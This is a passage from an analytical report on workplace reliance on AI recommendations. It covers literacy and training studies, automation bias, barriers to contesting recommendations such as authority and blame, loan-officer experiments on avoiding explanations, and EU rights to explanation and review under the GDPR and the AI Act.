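Answering habits could also contribute. A manager who readily agrees with statements will get a high literacy score, and may also answer "yes" when the dashboard doesn't contain enough information to tell. Scores on the three parts of the questionnaire were correlated, perhaps because all three partly measure general confidence, or perhaps because people who know more about one part know more about the others.

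A knowledge test avoids the problem of employees rating their own knowledge, but it covers only the topics its designers thought to include. An employee could correctly define machine learning and still not know that her firm's sales forecast ignores street festivals. Neither a self-rating nor a general test measures interpretive literacy, which concerns a particular recommendation and its explanation.

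Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, used both methods to form two groups. One was 96 students taking a university AI course, who had to pass a knowledge test and report at least some knowledge of AI. The other was 83 crowd-workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming and had never taken an AI class.

All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was. The numbers could show which move the program rated highest, but not why.

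Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons, but the students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. Many assumed that the numbers reflected a logical method and would help them find faults. Very few worked out what the numbers meant, even though the students had taken exams on the type of algorithm that produced them.

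People without an AI background trusted the numbers for a different reason. They ranked the robot that announced its moves higher for confidence, friendliness, understandability and deserving a second chance than the robot with numbers, but not higher for intelligence. Some took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

These were rankings of fictional robots, so they don't show whether either group would follow bad advice at work. But they suggest that a loan officer might be impressed by "+11" beside an applicant's loan size whether or not she knows how the system calculated it. Knowing more about AI could even strengthen her belief that the figure must be meaningful.

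### Lessons about AI and about oneself

An employer might respond to low AI literacy by teaching employees about machine learning, an approach that Chiang and Yin (2022) examine in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Ehsan and colleagues found that students who had taken a whole university course still read too much into numbers, which is a reason to have modest expectations of general instruction.

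Training on the specific task can also fall short. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials for people using a model to help them judge whether reviews were genuine. Guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not significantly raise trust in its predictions. Participants found the tutorial useful but often couldn't see why particular words counted as signs of deception. A loan officer who memorises that short job tenure raises an applicant's risk, without learning why, would have the same difficulty and wouldn't know when the rule stops applying.

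Other training tries to correct people's view of their own performance. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants did tasks with an AI system, went through a tutorial of this kind, and then did more tasks. Overall, neither their reliance nor their performance changed significantly. People who had underestimated themselves became significantly worse at both the tasks and relying on the AI appropriately. People who had overestimated themselves improved, but not significantly by the study's strict standard.

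The researchers conclude that the tutorial helped people who overrated themselves and harmed those who underrated themselves. Some of this may be regression to the mean. Suppose a participant gets five of six tasks right, partly by luck, and guesses that she got three. She counts as underestimating herself, but she would probably do worse on the next six tasks even without a tutorial. The harm is still plausible, because someone who learns that she is better than she thought may start rejecting good advice. A firm that tells employees how accurate they are should therefore also tell them how accurate the system is on the same cases.

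### Practising on a system's mistakes

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people where one AI fails. Their 150 crowd-workers either answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let the AI answer. The researchers built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

A third of the participants first practised on nine questions. After answering each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two similar questions that showed the limits of the lesson, one where it was better to rely on the AI and one where it was better not to. They then wrote down the lesson in their own words, for example that the AI was bad at questions about music. They could read these notes during the 15-question test, but could not see the AI's answer before deciding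 whether to use it. An untrained group could see its answer first.

The table shows how closely answers matched the correct wording, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | With training | Without training, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| When people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| When people let the AI answer | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 49% |

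In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, training did not raise overall accuracy. It helped people recognise questions they could answer well themselves, but not questions they should leave to the AI. The comparison is somewhat biased against the training, because people who could see the AI's answer may have pressed the button when they agreed with it, to save typing. The study did not measure trust.

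Half the trained participants drew the right lessons from the practice questions. They scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the other half, though this may be because they were more careful readers. The choice of practice material also seems to have mattered. Only 14 of 50 people drew the right lessons in a third group, which practised on questions chosen by another method and did not see the contrasting pairs.

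Even people with accurate notes often ignored them, so training can teach people where a system fails without getting them to act on it.

The simulated AI was also much easier to learn about than most real systems. Mozannar and colleagues had first analysed a leading question-answering model of the time and found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. An employee using a system like that would have fewer patterns to learn and fewer chances to use them.

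In later work by Mozannar, described by MIT News, software works out the lesson instead of leaving that to the learner. It looks for kinds of cases where people should rely on the AI or ignore it, and writes a rule for each. For a task of spotting traffic lights in photographs, one rule might be to ignore the AI on pictures of highways at night. People practise on examples of each rule, see how often they and the AI are right on such cases, and repeat the exercises they got wrong. This should help people who can't find the pattern themselves, though they still have to act on the rules.

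Employees can also learn to trust a system too much if it never fails during practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

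Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. Since every radiologist saw the ten right suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the errors. Vendor demonstrations often also present a series of well-chosen successes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends running simulations with deliberately wrong advice and having clinicians make their own assessment first. This is a sensible response to automation bias, but the recommendation is not evidence that such training works.

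Knowing the job helps in other fields too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring with an AI's suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. When it added only written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. These rates include mistakes people might have made without the AI, but they suggest that a course for experienced staff should include wrong recommendations with convincing reasons, because professional knowledge may protect them less against these.

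Employees can keep practicing after a system is in use. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a system by Te'eni and colleagues in which people and a machine-learning model classified messages from cybersecurity forums and gave each other feedback. Both improved over eight rounds. These were case studies, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

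### When nobody knows the right answer

Exercises that reveal the right answer suit tasks involving loans or traffic lights better than child welfare work. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an agency whose staff screened reports of child maltreatment with an AI's risk score. The staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. A worker could therefore disagree with a high score without thinking the prediction was wrong. The agency meant the staff's judgments and the model's predictions to complement each other, but staff were unsure how to combine them.

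*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online experiment on this kind of screening. Novices were given quick, low-stakes practice at making decisions with an AI. Afterwards, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written reasons show that they used the narrative in each case file, which the AI could not read, to decide when to rely on its prediction.

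This training changed how much the novices relied on the recommendations, apparently for a good reason, because they were using private information. But the result can't show that children would be safer, since the novices were compared with experienced workers, who may all make the same mistakes. The participants also weren't child-welfare staff. An agency could use the same exercise for recruits, but it would first need to decide which of its experienced workers' habits are worth passing on.

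### Fitting the work to the employee

Training may achieve little if a system does not fit how employees work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company. They classified staff by cognitive style, or how people prefer to think, decide and organise their work. "Adaptors" broadly prefer to work within established methods, and "innovators" prefer to change them.

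Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent* compares three groups of staff. One group worked as usual, and another received a standard version of an AI tool. For the third, the researchers matched work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each person's style. Staff with this tailored version booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers, and sold 16% more. With the standard version, both meetings and sales fell by 20%.

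Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that the standard version caused conflicts and confusion about people's roles. For example, a salesperson might not know whether she may ignore the tool's choice of doctors to visit, or whether ignoring it will affect her bonus. Teaching her to read the recommendation would not answer either question. The University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* reports that tailoring also led people to use the system more, which partly explains the better results.

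Because the researchers changed all four things together, the experiment can't show how much the training contributed. It also measured sales, not whether staff became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. But it shows that giving everyone the same tool and the same instructions can be worse than giving them no tool.

### What a course would have to teach

A course for loan officers should mostly cover the system they will use and spend little time on how neural networks work. Officers need to know which inputs the system uses, since knowing a model's inputs helped people decide when to adjust forecasts. They also need to know what it predicts. If a score gives the chance of a missed payment in the next year, for example, an officer can't tell from it whether the applicant will eventually repay the loan.

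Most of the remaining time should go to practice files. The officer would decide each case, see the recommendation and its explanation, decide again, and then learn the outcome. Some recommendations should be wrong but come with persuasive reasons, and others should look odd but be right, so that she doesn't just learn to distrust the system. Pairs of similar files, one where the system is reliable and one where it isn't, would show her how far each lesson applies. The exercises should also include questions that the explanation can't answer, such as whether a counterfactual names the most important factor, because people often read more into explanations than they contain.

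She should finish with a record of how often she and the system were right on each kind of file, such as those of salaried and self-employed applicants.

### How an employer could test a course

Attendance records might help an employer meet a legal duty on AI literacy, but they don't show whether anyone learned anything. Asking employees whether they feel more confident could mislead the employer, since the HR managers who felt most knowledgeable did worst on the plain dashboard.

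*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a more useful design for a related kind of training. Participants take a baseline test, the researchers randomly choose who receives about three working days of training, and everyone then takes a second test that partly overlaps with the first. A lender could do this without denying anyone the course by training half its officers now and the rest after the second test.

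Suppose each officer judges 40 old files, and the system got 30 of them right and 10 wrong. The table shows invented averages for officers without training and for officers who took one of two courses.

| | No course | Course that makes officers cautious | Course that makes officers discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 30) | 24 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
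| Right decisions (of 40) | 28 | 26 | 32 |

Both courses reduce over-reliance, but officers make worse decisions after the first course than they did before it. That course would still have looked successful in a test that used only wrong recommendations. Only officers who took the second course do better than the system would alone, making 32 right decisions compared with the system's 30.

Small firms will struggle to measure such differences. With ten officers in each group and ten wrong recommendations per officer, the lender would be comparing 100 decisions from one group with 100 from the other. The margin of error for the difference in acceptance rates would be about 14 percentage points, or more if officers differ widely in skill. Using more files would help, but the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it approved. It could create more test cases by planting factual errors in files,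 such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer.

Officers may also be more alert during a test than on a busy workday, so the lender should repeat the comparison in daily work a few months later, using a random sample of files on which officers decide before they see the recommendation. It should also write new practice files whenever the vendor updates the model, because officers may otherwise keep correcting for a weakness the system no longer has.

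## Why might an employee who understands a recommendation still not challenge it?

An employee may understand a recommendation and believe it is wrong, but still not challenge it. To challenge it, she also needs evidence about the case, the authority to depart from the recommendation, enough time, a person or process that has to respond to her, and protection from blame if she is wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts relative to her income. The lender has met its duty to explain, but she has no way to show that the refusal was a mistake. The paper concludes that people can have a perfect explanation of a decision and still be unable to contest it. A loan officer can likewise understand why a system recommends refusing a loan but have no way to challenge the recommendation.

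### A perfect explanation and no way to object

In an invented example, a system recommends rejecting a loan applicant because it estimates a 31% chance of default and the lender's limit is 25%. The explanation attributes eight percentage points to a missed payment last year. It describes the system accurately, since without the missed payment the system would estimate 23% and recommend approval. The loan officer suspects that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. In each row of the table, she lacks just one of the things she needs to challenge the recommendation.

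| What the officer lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Evidence about the case | She can't open the payment record, so she has only a suspicion. |
| Authority | She can prove the mix-up, but the software only lets her confirm the refusal. |
| Time | Correcting the record takes 40 minutes. Clearing sixty files in an eight-hour day leaves her eight minutes for each. |
| Someone who must answer | She may approve the loan once the credit agency confirms the error, but nobody at the agency has to reply. |
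| Protection from blame | She could approve the loan today, but a default would count against her, while nobody would ever notice a wrongful refusal. |

A clearer explanation would not help her in any of these situations. In *Shaping Our Tools*, a chapter first circulated in 2019, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue that professionals need contestability, which they define as the ability to challenge machine predictions. In their view, people who focus on explanations tend to treat a challenge as something that happens outside the system, through an appeal or an exception. They want professionals to be able to question a system while they use it, and designers to build professionals' knowledge into it.

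Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning tool for assessing psychotherapists, recommended letting users trace each prediction back to its sources, ask questions and record disagreements. A similar screen for the loan officer might let her click on the missed payment, see the record behind it, mark it as disputed and get a new estimate. Such a screen would give her evidence and save her time, but only her employer can give her authority and protect her from blame.

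Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". Their chapter makes an argument about what professionals need but does not measure whether contestable systems lead to better decisions.

### Challenging a result without understanding the model

The applicant could contest the refusal without knowing anything about how the model works, including why a missed payment adds eight points. He could show that the refusal rests on a false fact by bringing a bank statement that confirms he paid on time.

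*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the similar point that information can support a challenge to a fully automated decision without explaining it. For example, learning that a model was very uncertain about a case is a reason to look again, even though it doesn't explain the result. An error can also come from outside the model's logic. In the mix-up, the model handles the missed payment correctly, so even a perfect account of its logic would not reveal that the payment belongs to somebody else.

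The same paper distinguishes two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A different date of birth on the payment record would probably meet the triggering standard. To meet the overturn standard, the applicant might need both proof that the record isn't his and a corrected estimate below 25%.

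*Beyond Explanation* proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights" as a way to get that estimate. People affected by a decision could resubmit their case with changed inputs, see whether the result changes, and use what they find in an appeal. The lender would not have to disclose how its model works. Here, removing the missed payment would lower the estimate from 31% to 23%.

Lenders may not volunteer such a test. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) says that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence they could use to challenge decisions. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, an account of research on public services, adds that contesting a decision takes effort and that applicants might not succeed without support.

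Some of the procedures it describes let people give the facts before a decision is made, so that they don't need to appeal. In the United States, for instance, applicants had the right to provide context before an agency rejected them over a criminal record. A lender could likewise ask the applicant about the missed payment before the officer decides, which would also give the officer evidence she lacks.

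Having the facts isn't always enough to challenge a recommendation. Unless an applicant knows that the system used a missed payment, he won't think to bring the bank statement that could disprove it. And if he did miss the payment, his own records can't show that the model gives missed payments too much weight.

### Experts who had to present decisions they could not change

Some employees have no authority to override a system but still have to justify its decisions to other people. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, compared three workplaces where managers had handed decisions to an AI. They observed loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm, and interviewed these experts and the people they explained the decisions to.

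Consultants at the bank used to rely on their own judgement in borderline cases, for example by granting a loan at a higher interest rate. From 2017, they entered the customer's data and clicked a button marked "make a decision". If the AI refused the loan, it also produced a page of reasons, which consultants often found baffling. One described a customer who had no debts and an above-average income but was refused for an "unstable financial situation".

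Consultants feared that customers would see them as unnecessary, so they kept the screen turned away and gave their own reasons. Mayer and colleagues call this masking, which means hiding the AI's output and explaining its decision in terms of one's own expertise. One consultant found it convenient to blame new income thresholds caused by inflation, because customers couldn't know otherwise. Another told a customer he must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer said he had no outstanding debts.

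Masking also makes a decision harder to contest. A customer who believes the invented reason may spend weeks checking his credit history and find nothing wrong, while the real reason goes unexamined. Customers at the bank rarely argued, and some planned to try a competitor instead, so the consultants got little criticism and continued masking.

Seed sorters at one company judged seeds by sight and touch until it introduced machines that combined X-ray and other images with machine learning. The machines sorted seeds immediately after evaluating them, so nobody could overturn a decision. When supply chain managers asked why a machine had rejected part of a batch, sorters would blame colour or size, even if the model had not based its decision on either.

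But the supply chain managers complained, because they needed to know exactly what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The sorters, who already watched the machines every day, began to study the images. They noticed patterns that might mean late or uneven growth, and ran small research projects to compare image features with results in the field. Then they showed managers the images and explained what the images meant for a particular buyer or climate. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing" because the sorters added new expertise to the AI's output.

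Senior managers had long doubted recruiters' choice of candidates, believing that they themselves knew better who would succeed in the business. In 2018 the firm introduced an AI that selected candidates for interview from personality data, and recruiters lost access to CVs and motivation letters. Many recruiters didn't understand the AI's scores and graphs, but they put them in their presentations because managers found data harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. This practice, called showcasing, means displaying the AI's output openly and keeping one's own judgement out of the explanation.

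It worked until managers began to ask what the numbers meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. Over four months, recruiters and developers designed a new report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees, highlighted weak traits and suggested interview questions. Mayer and colleagues call this calibrating, or adjusting the AI's output to seem self-explanatory.

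The experts acted differently depending on whether their audience valued their knowledge as different from its own, and whether the two groups met often enough for the experts to learn what the audience needed.

| | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Loan customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Did the audience value their expertise as distinct? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
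| Contact with the same people | Usually one meeting | Continuous | Continuous |
| First practice | Masking | Masking | Showcasing |
| Later practice | Masking | Enhancing | Calibrating |

There were only three cases, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. For example, seed sorters could learn what happened to the seeds they had sorted, while loan consultants might never learn whether a rejected customer would have repaid. Mayer and colleagues studied whether experts kept their authority and did not assess whether the AI's decisions were right.

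Better explanations made the decisions more persuasive, which could discourage a challenge. Supply chain managers used the sorters' images to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. Senior managers used the new recruitment report to settle doubts about candidates. But the recruiters had chosen its benchmarks and presented the result as neutral, so managers could easily miss that there was a choice to question. An employee who has to defend a decision she can't change also has little reason to look for its flaws, since finding one only makes her job harder.

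### When accepting is the safe choice

Employees who have the authority to challenge a recommendation may not use it if they expect to take the blame. Suppose the lender earns $2,000 when a borrower repays and loses $6,000 when one defaults. It breaks even at a 25% chance of default, because 0.75 × 2,000 = 0.25 × 6,000. If the officer learns that the applicant's real chance of default is 5%, approving the loan earns the lender an average of 0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 6,000 = $1,600.

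Even with good evidence that the borrower would repay, the loan officer may have something to lose and nothing to gain by overriding the system's refusal. If she approves the loan and he repays it, she gets no credit, but if he defaults, her manager asks why she ignored the system. If she accepts the refusal, nobody will find out whether he would have repaid.

Kluttz and colleagues warn that new technology can reduce people's control over decisions while leaving them to take the blame for failures. They cite Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

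*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also argues that over-reliance comes partly from incentives that don't match what the organisation wants, and not only from the person who over-relies. In the study, dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but static ones led people to pursue the reward in ways that hurt performance. A lender that paid officers a fixed bonus for each override could have the same problem, because officers could earn it by rejecting good recommendations.

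If employees must give a written reason only when they override a recommendation, accepting it is quicker as well as safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for both choices and checking a sample of acceptances for rubber-stamping. It adds that where a firm measures how many cases employees get through, overriding a recommendation should not hurt their careers.

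Employees should remain responsible even when they are protected from blame. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented an AI as an employee. They also held individuals less accountable for errors, by nine percentage points, and the AI more accountable, by eight.

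The fall in errors found may not apply to managers in general. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Differences between the three groups were not statistically significant overall, but a large difference appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees". The lender might sensibly protect an officer who overrides for a documented reason, even if the loan goes bad, while still holding her responsible for checking.

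### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Incentives can also discourage people from finding out whether there is anything to challenge. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online participants act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants, who could either follow the AI and approve only one borrower or override it and approve both.

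Half the participants were to receive a fixed bonus of $0.50, whether or not the loan was repaid. The others were to receive $1.00 if it was repaid, so they had a stake in repayment, as the lender did. These amounts come from Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*.

Most participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but fewer than half chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that in an earlier version of the paper, the gap in avoiding explanations was about ten points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

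Chan used control conditions to test whether these participants simply disliked extra information. In one, the borrowers differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of in race and gender, and the gap between the two bonus groups almost vanished. The gap also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. Participants with a stake in repayment therefore seem to have avoided learning about discrimination in particular.

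They had a reason to avoid this information, because it changed what people did. According to Altiorem, seeing an explanation that the AI had counted race and gender against the high-risk borrower made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. That is a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. The result held after Chan accounted for how accurate people thought the AI's predictions were. These participants apparently objected to the recommendation as unfair, whether or not they thought it was accurate.

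Someone who skips the explanation can follow the profitable recommendation without having to confront any bias behind it. Chan calls this wilful ignorance, and other participants disapproved of it. When they could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part.

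The bonus explains only part of the avoidance, since more than half of participants skipped the explanation overall and the gap between the bonus groups was about nine points. Many may not have wanted to read it. Participants also made a single decision for a dollar or less. Loan officers have more money at stake, but they also have professional duties and may have to account for their decisions.

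### Why people undervalue an explanation they could use

Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness. Participants only had to predict whether a borrower, whom an AI had labelled high risk, had repaid a loan. They offered less for an explanation after reading a note that the borrower's employment gap was harmless.

Participants should have offered more for the explanation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the gap causes half of all such labels, and borrowers with the label default 70% of the time whatever caused it. Before reading the note, a participant should predict default in either case and will be right 70% of the time, so the explanation is worth nothing to her. The note says that this gap was harmless, so a borrower who was labelled because of it really has only a 20% chance of default, while any other borrower with the label still has a 70% chance.

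Without the explanation, she now faces an average default chance of 45%, so she should predict repayment and will be right 55% of the time. With the explanation, she can predict repayment if the gap caused the label and default if it didn't, and will be right (80% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 75% of the time. Because of the note, the explanation now raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Participants had good reason to state their true valuations. In the method Chan used, a buyer states the most she would pay, a random draw sets the price, and she buys only if the price is no higher than her limit. Understating her limit never lowers the price, but it can make her miss a purchase she would have wanted. The registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), also included people who would see the explanation only after their prediction was final. The explanation could not help them predict, so their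 offers would measure curiosity.

Everyone saw the note second, so offers might have fallen partly because people had lost interest. But lost interest can't easily explain the whole result, because participants whom Chan walked through the reasoning also saw the note second, and they raised their offers. The experiment suggests that an employee who has information the system lacks, and so is best placed to challenge its recommendation, may not ask for the explanation that would show her whether to do so.

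### Acceptance, legitimacy and the cost of overrides

Firms can easily mistake a lack of challenges for approval. *Against acceptance as legitimacy* (2026) notes that people increasingly assess algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or evaluate workers, by whether workers keep using the systems, comply with them or adapt to them. But a system is legitimate only if the people under it have good reason to accept its authority, and they may comply without one. The loan officer would accept the mistaken refusal in every row of the table above.

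One of the bank's customers responded to a consultant's explanation with "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best", but customers often remained unconvinced. Workers may also resist without making a formal challenge. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) examines how platforms respond to "algoactivism", workers' efforts to resist or get around the software that manages them. Platforms keep adapting to these efforts, which can leave workers with less room to act. If workarounds become rarer, workers may have accepted the system, or the platform may have blocked them.

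The evidence for this view is mainly conceptual arguments, interviews and observation. It shows that people can comply with decisions they don't endorse, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Managers worry instead that employees who reject good advice often make things worse. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* states that in many settings people do not outperform AI advisers, and predicts that the gap will grow. Measured results support this concern, including the lost sales at Tapestry and the poor record of most bail judges who overrode an algorithm. One of the seed sorters admitted to sometimes disagreeing with the machine, then hearing from buyers that the seed was good.

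Such results are strong evidence about the outcomes researchers measured, usually sales, profits, defaults or prediction errors. They do not show whether people had a fair chance to object, and a firm's measure of success can leave out what they object to. In Chan's experiment, following the AI maximised profit, so an override would count as a costly mistake when judged by profit, even if the participant was objecting to discrimination.

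Employees in the same workplace may override too many good recommendations and still be unable to get a bad one changed. A firm could address both problems by letting any employee trigger a review but requiring stronger evidence to overturn a recommendation.

Suppose loan officers doubt 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and 40 of the 100 are wrong. If the officers override all 100, they correct 40 mistakes and make 60 new ones, so the lender ends up with 20 fewer right decisions. If they instead send the 100 to a reviewer who overturns 32 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 9 of the 60 right ones, the lender gains 23 right decisions. The lender has to pay for 100 reviews, and the reviewer needs the time, evidence and authority that the officers lacked. But the lender also learns how many objections were justified, which it can't tell from an acceptance rate.

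## What can a worker legally demand: an explanation, or a review?

In the European Union, a worker can usually demand both an explanation and a review if software alone makes a serious decision about her. Her rights are weaker if a manager decides with a system's help, and in December 2026 most of the rules meant to strengthen them do not yet apply. People who get work through an app, such as couriers, have the strongest rights on paper, but those rights depend on national laws that were due on 2 December.

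The law gives fewer direct rights to an employee who uses recommendations about other people than to one who is the subject of them. For the user, it mainly sets out what vendors and employers must provide. The table covers both positions. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and the AI Act is its general law on artificial intelligence.

| Provision | Whom it protects | What triggers it | What it gives | Position in December 2026 |
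|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the decision is about | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Information about the logic involved | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same person | The same kind of decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who work with AI | Use of any AI system | Support for AI literacy | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
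| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Staff who oversee high-risk systems | Use of a high-risk system | Output they can interpret and override, training and authority | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Workers subject to such systems | Use of a high-risk system at work | Notice only | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person the decision is about | A seriously harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | Explanation only | Formally since 2 August 2026, with unclear effect |
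| Platform Work Directive, Articles 9 to 11 | People who work through platforms | A decision that an automated system makes or supports | Explanation, review and correction | Depends on national law |

### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

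The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many workplace decisions. An applicant can use the article if recruitment software rejects him without anyone looking at his application, but generally not if a recruiter reads the application and considers the software's score before rejecting him.

However, the article can still apply to a decision that a person has signed off on. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to contract with someone. An employee could make a similar argument if her manager approves every ranking without reading it, but she would struggle to prove this from a log that records only how often he agreed with the software.

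### What a meaningful explanation must contain

Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

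The court ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her personal data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the Austrian court confirmed that the result the agency gave her differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

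The words "actually applied" in effect create a legal requirement that an explanation match the calculation used. A fluent rationale that misdescribes the calculation, like the one Pratama and Tseng found, would not meet it. But the person receiving a false explanation may have no way to tell that it is false. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her score on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU did not adopt that list as the standard.

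It suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Readers in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues often misinterpreted this kind of explanation, which is called counterfactual.

Firms cannot avoid explaining a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

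The ruling treats the explanation as a way to help people contest a decision, since they can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons for it. Getting an explanation can be slow, as CK's case shows. An Austrian court found in her favour in October 2019, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce its decision. More than five years later, the CJEU clarified what the agency owed her, and the case still had to go back to a court in Vienna.

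### What the AI Act gives, and when

The AI Act covers more than decisions that software makes alone, but its main protections apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, and for assessing people's creditworthiness. A loan officer's system would normally be high-risk, while a stock planner's would not.

The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

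The omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, employers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. So a loan officer who can't understand her system's explanations has no standard to show that her employer has missed. A general course might satisfy the duty, even though such courses don't reliably teach people to use recommendations well.

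Article 14 will be more specific. The current text, published online by the European Commission as *Article 14*, requires vendors to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias. These abilities come close to interpretive literacy, but the article does not require evidence that overseers catch errors in practice.

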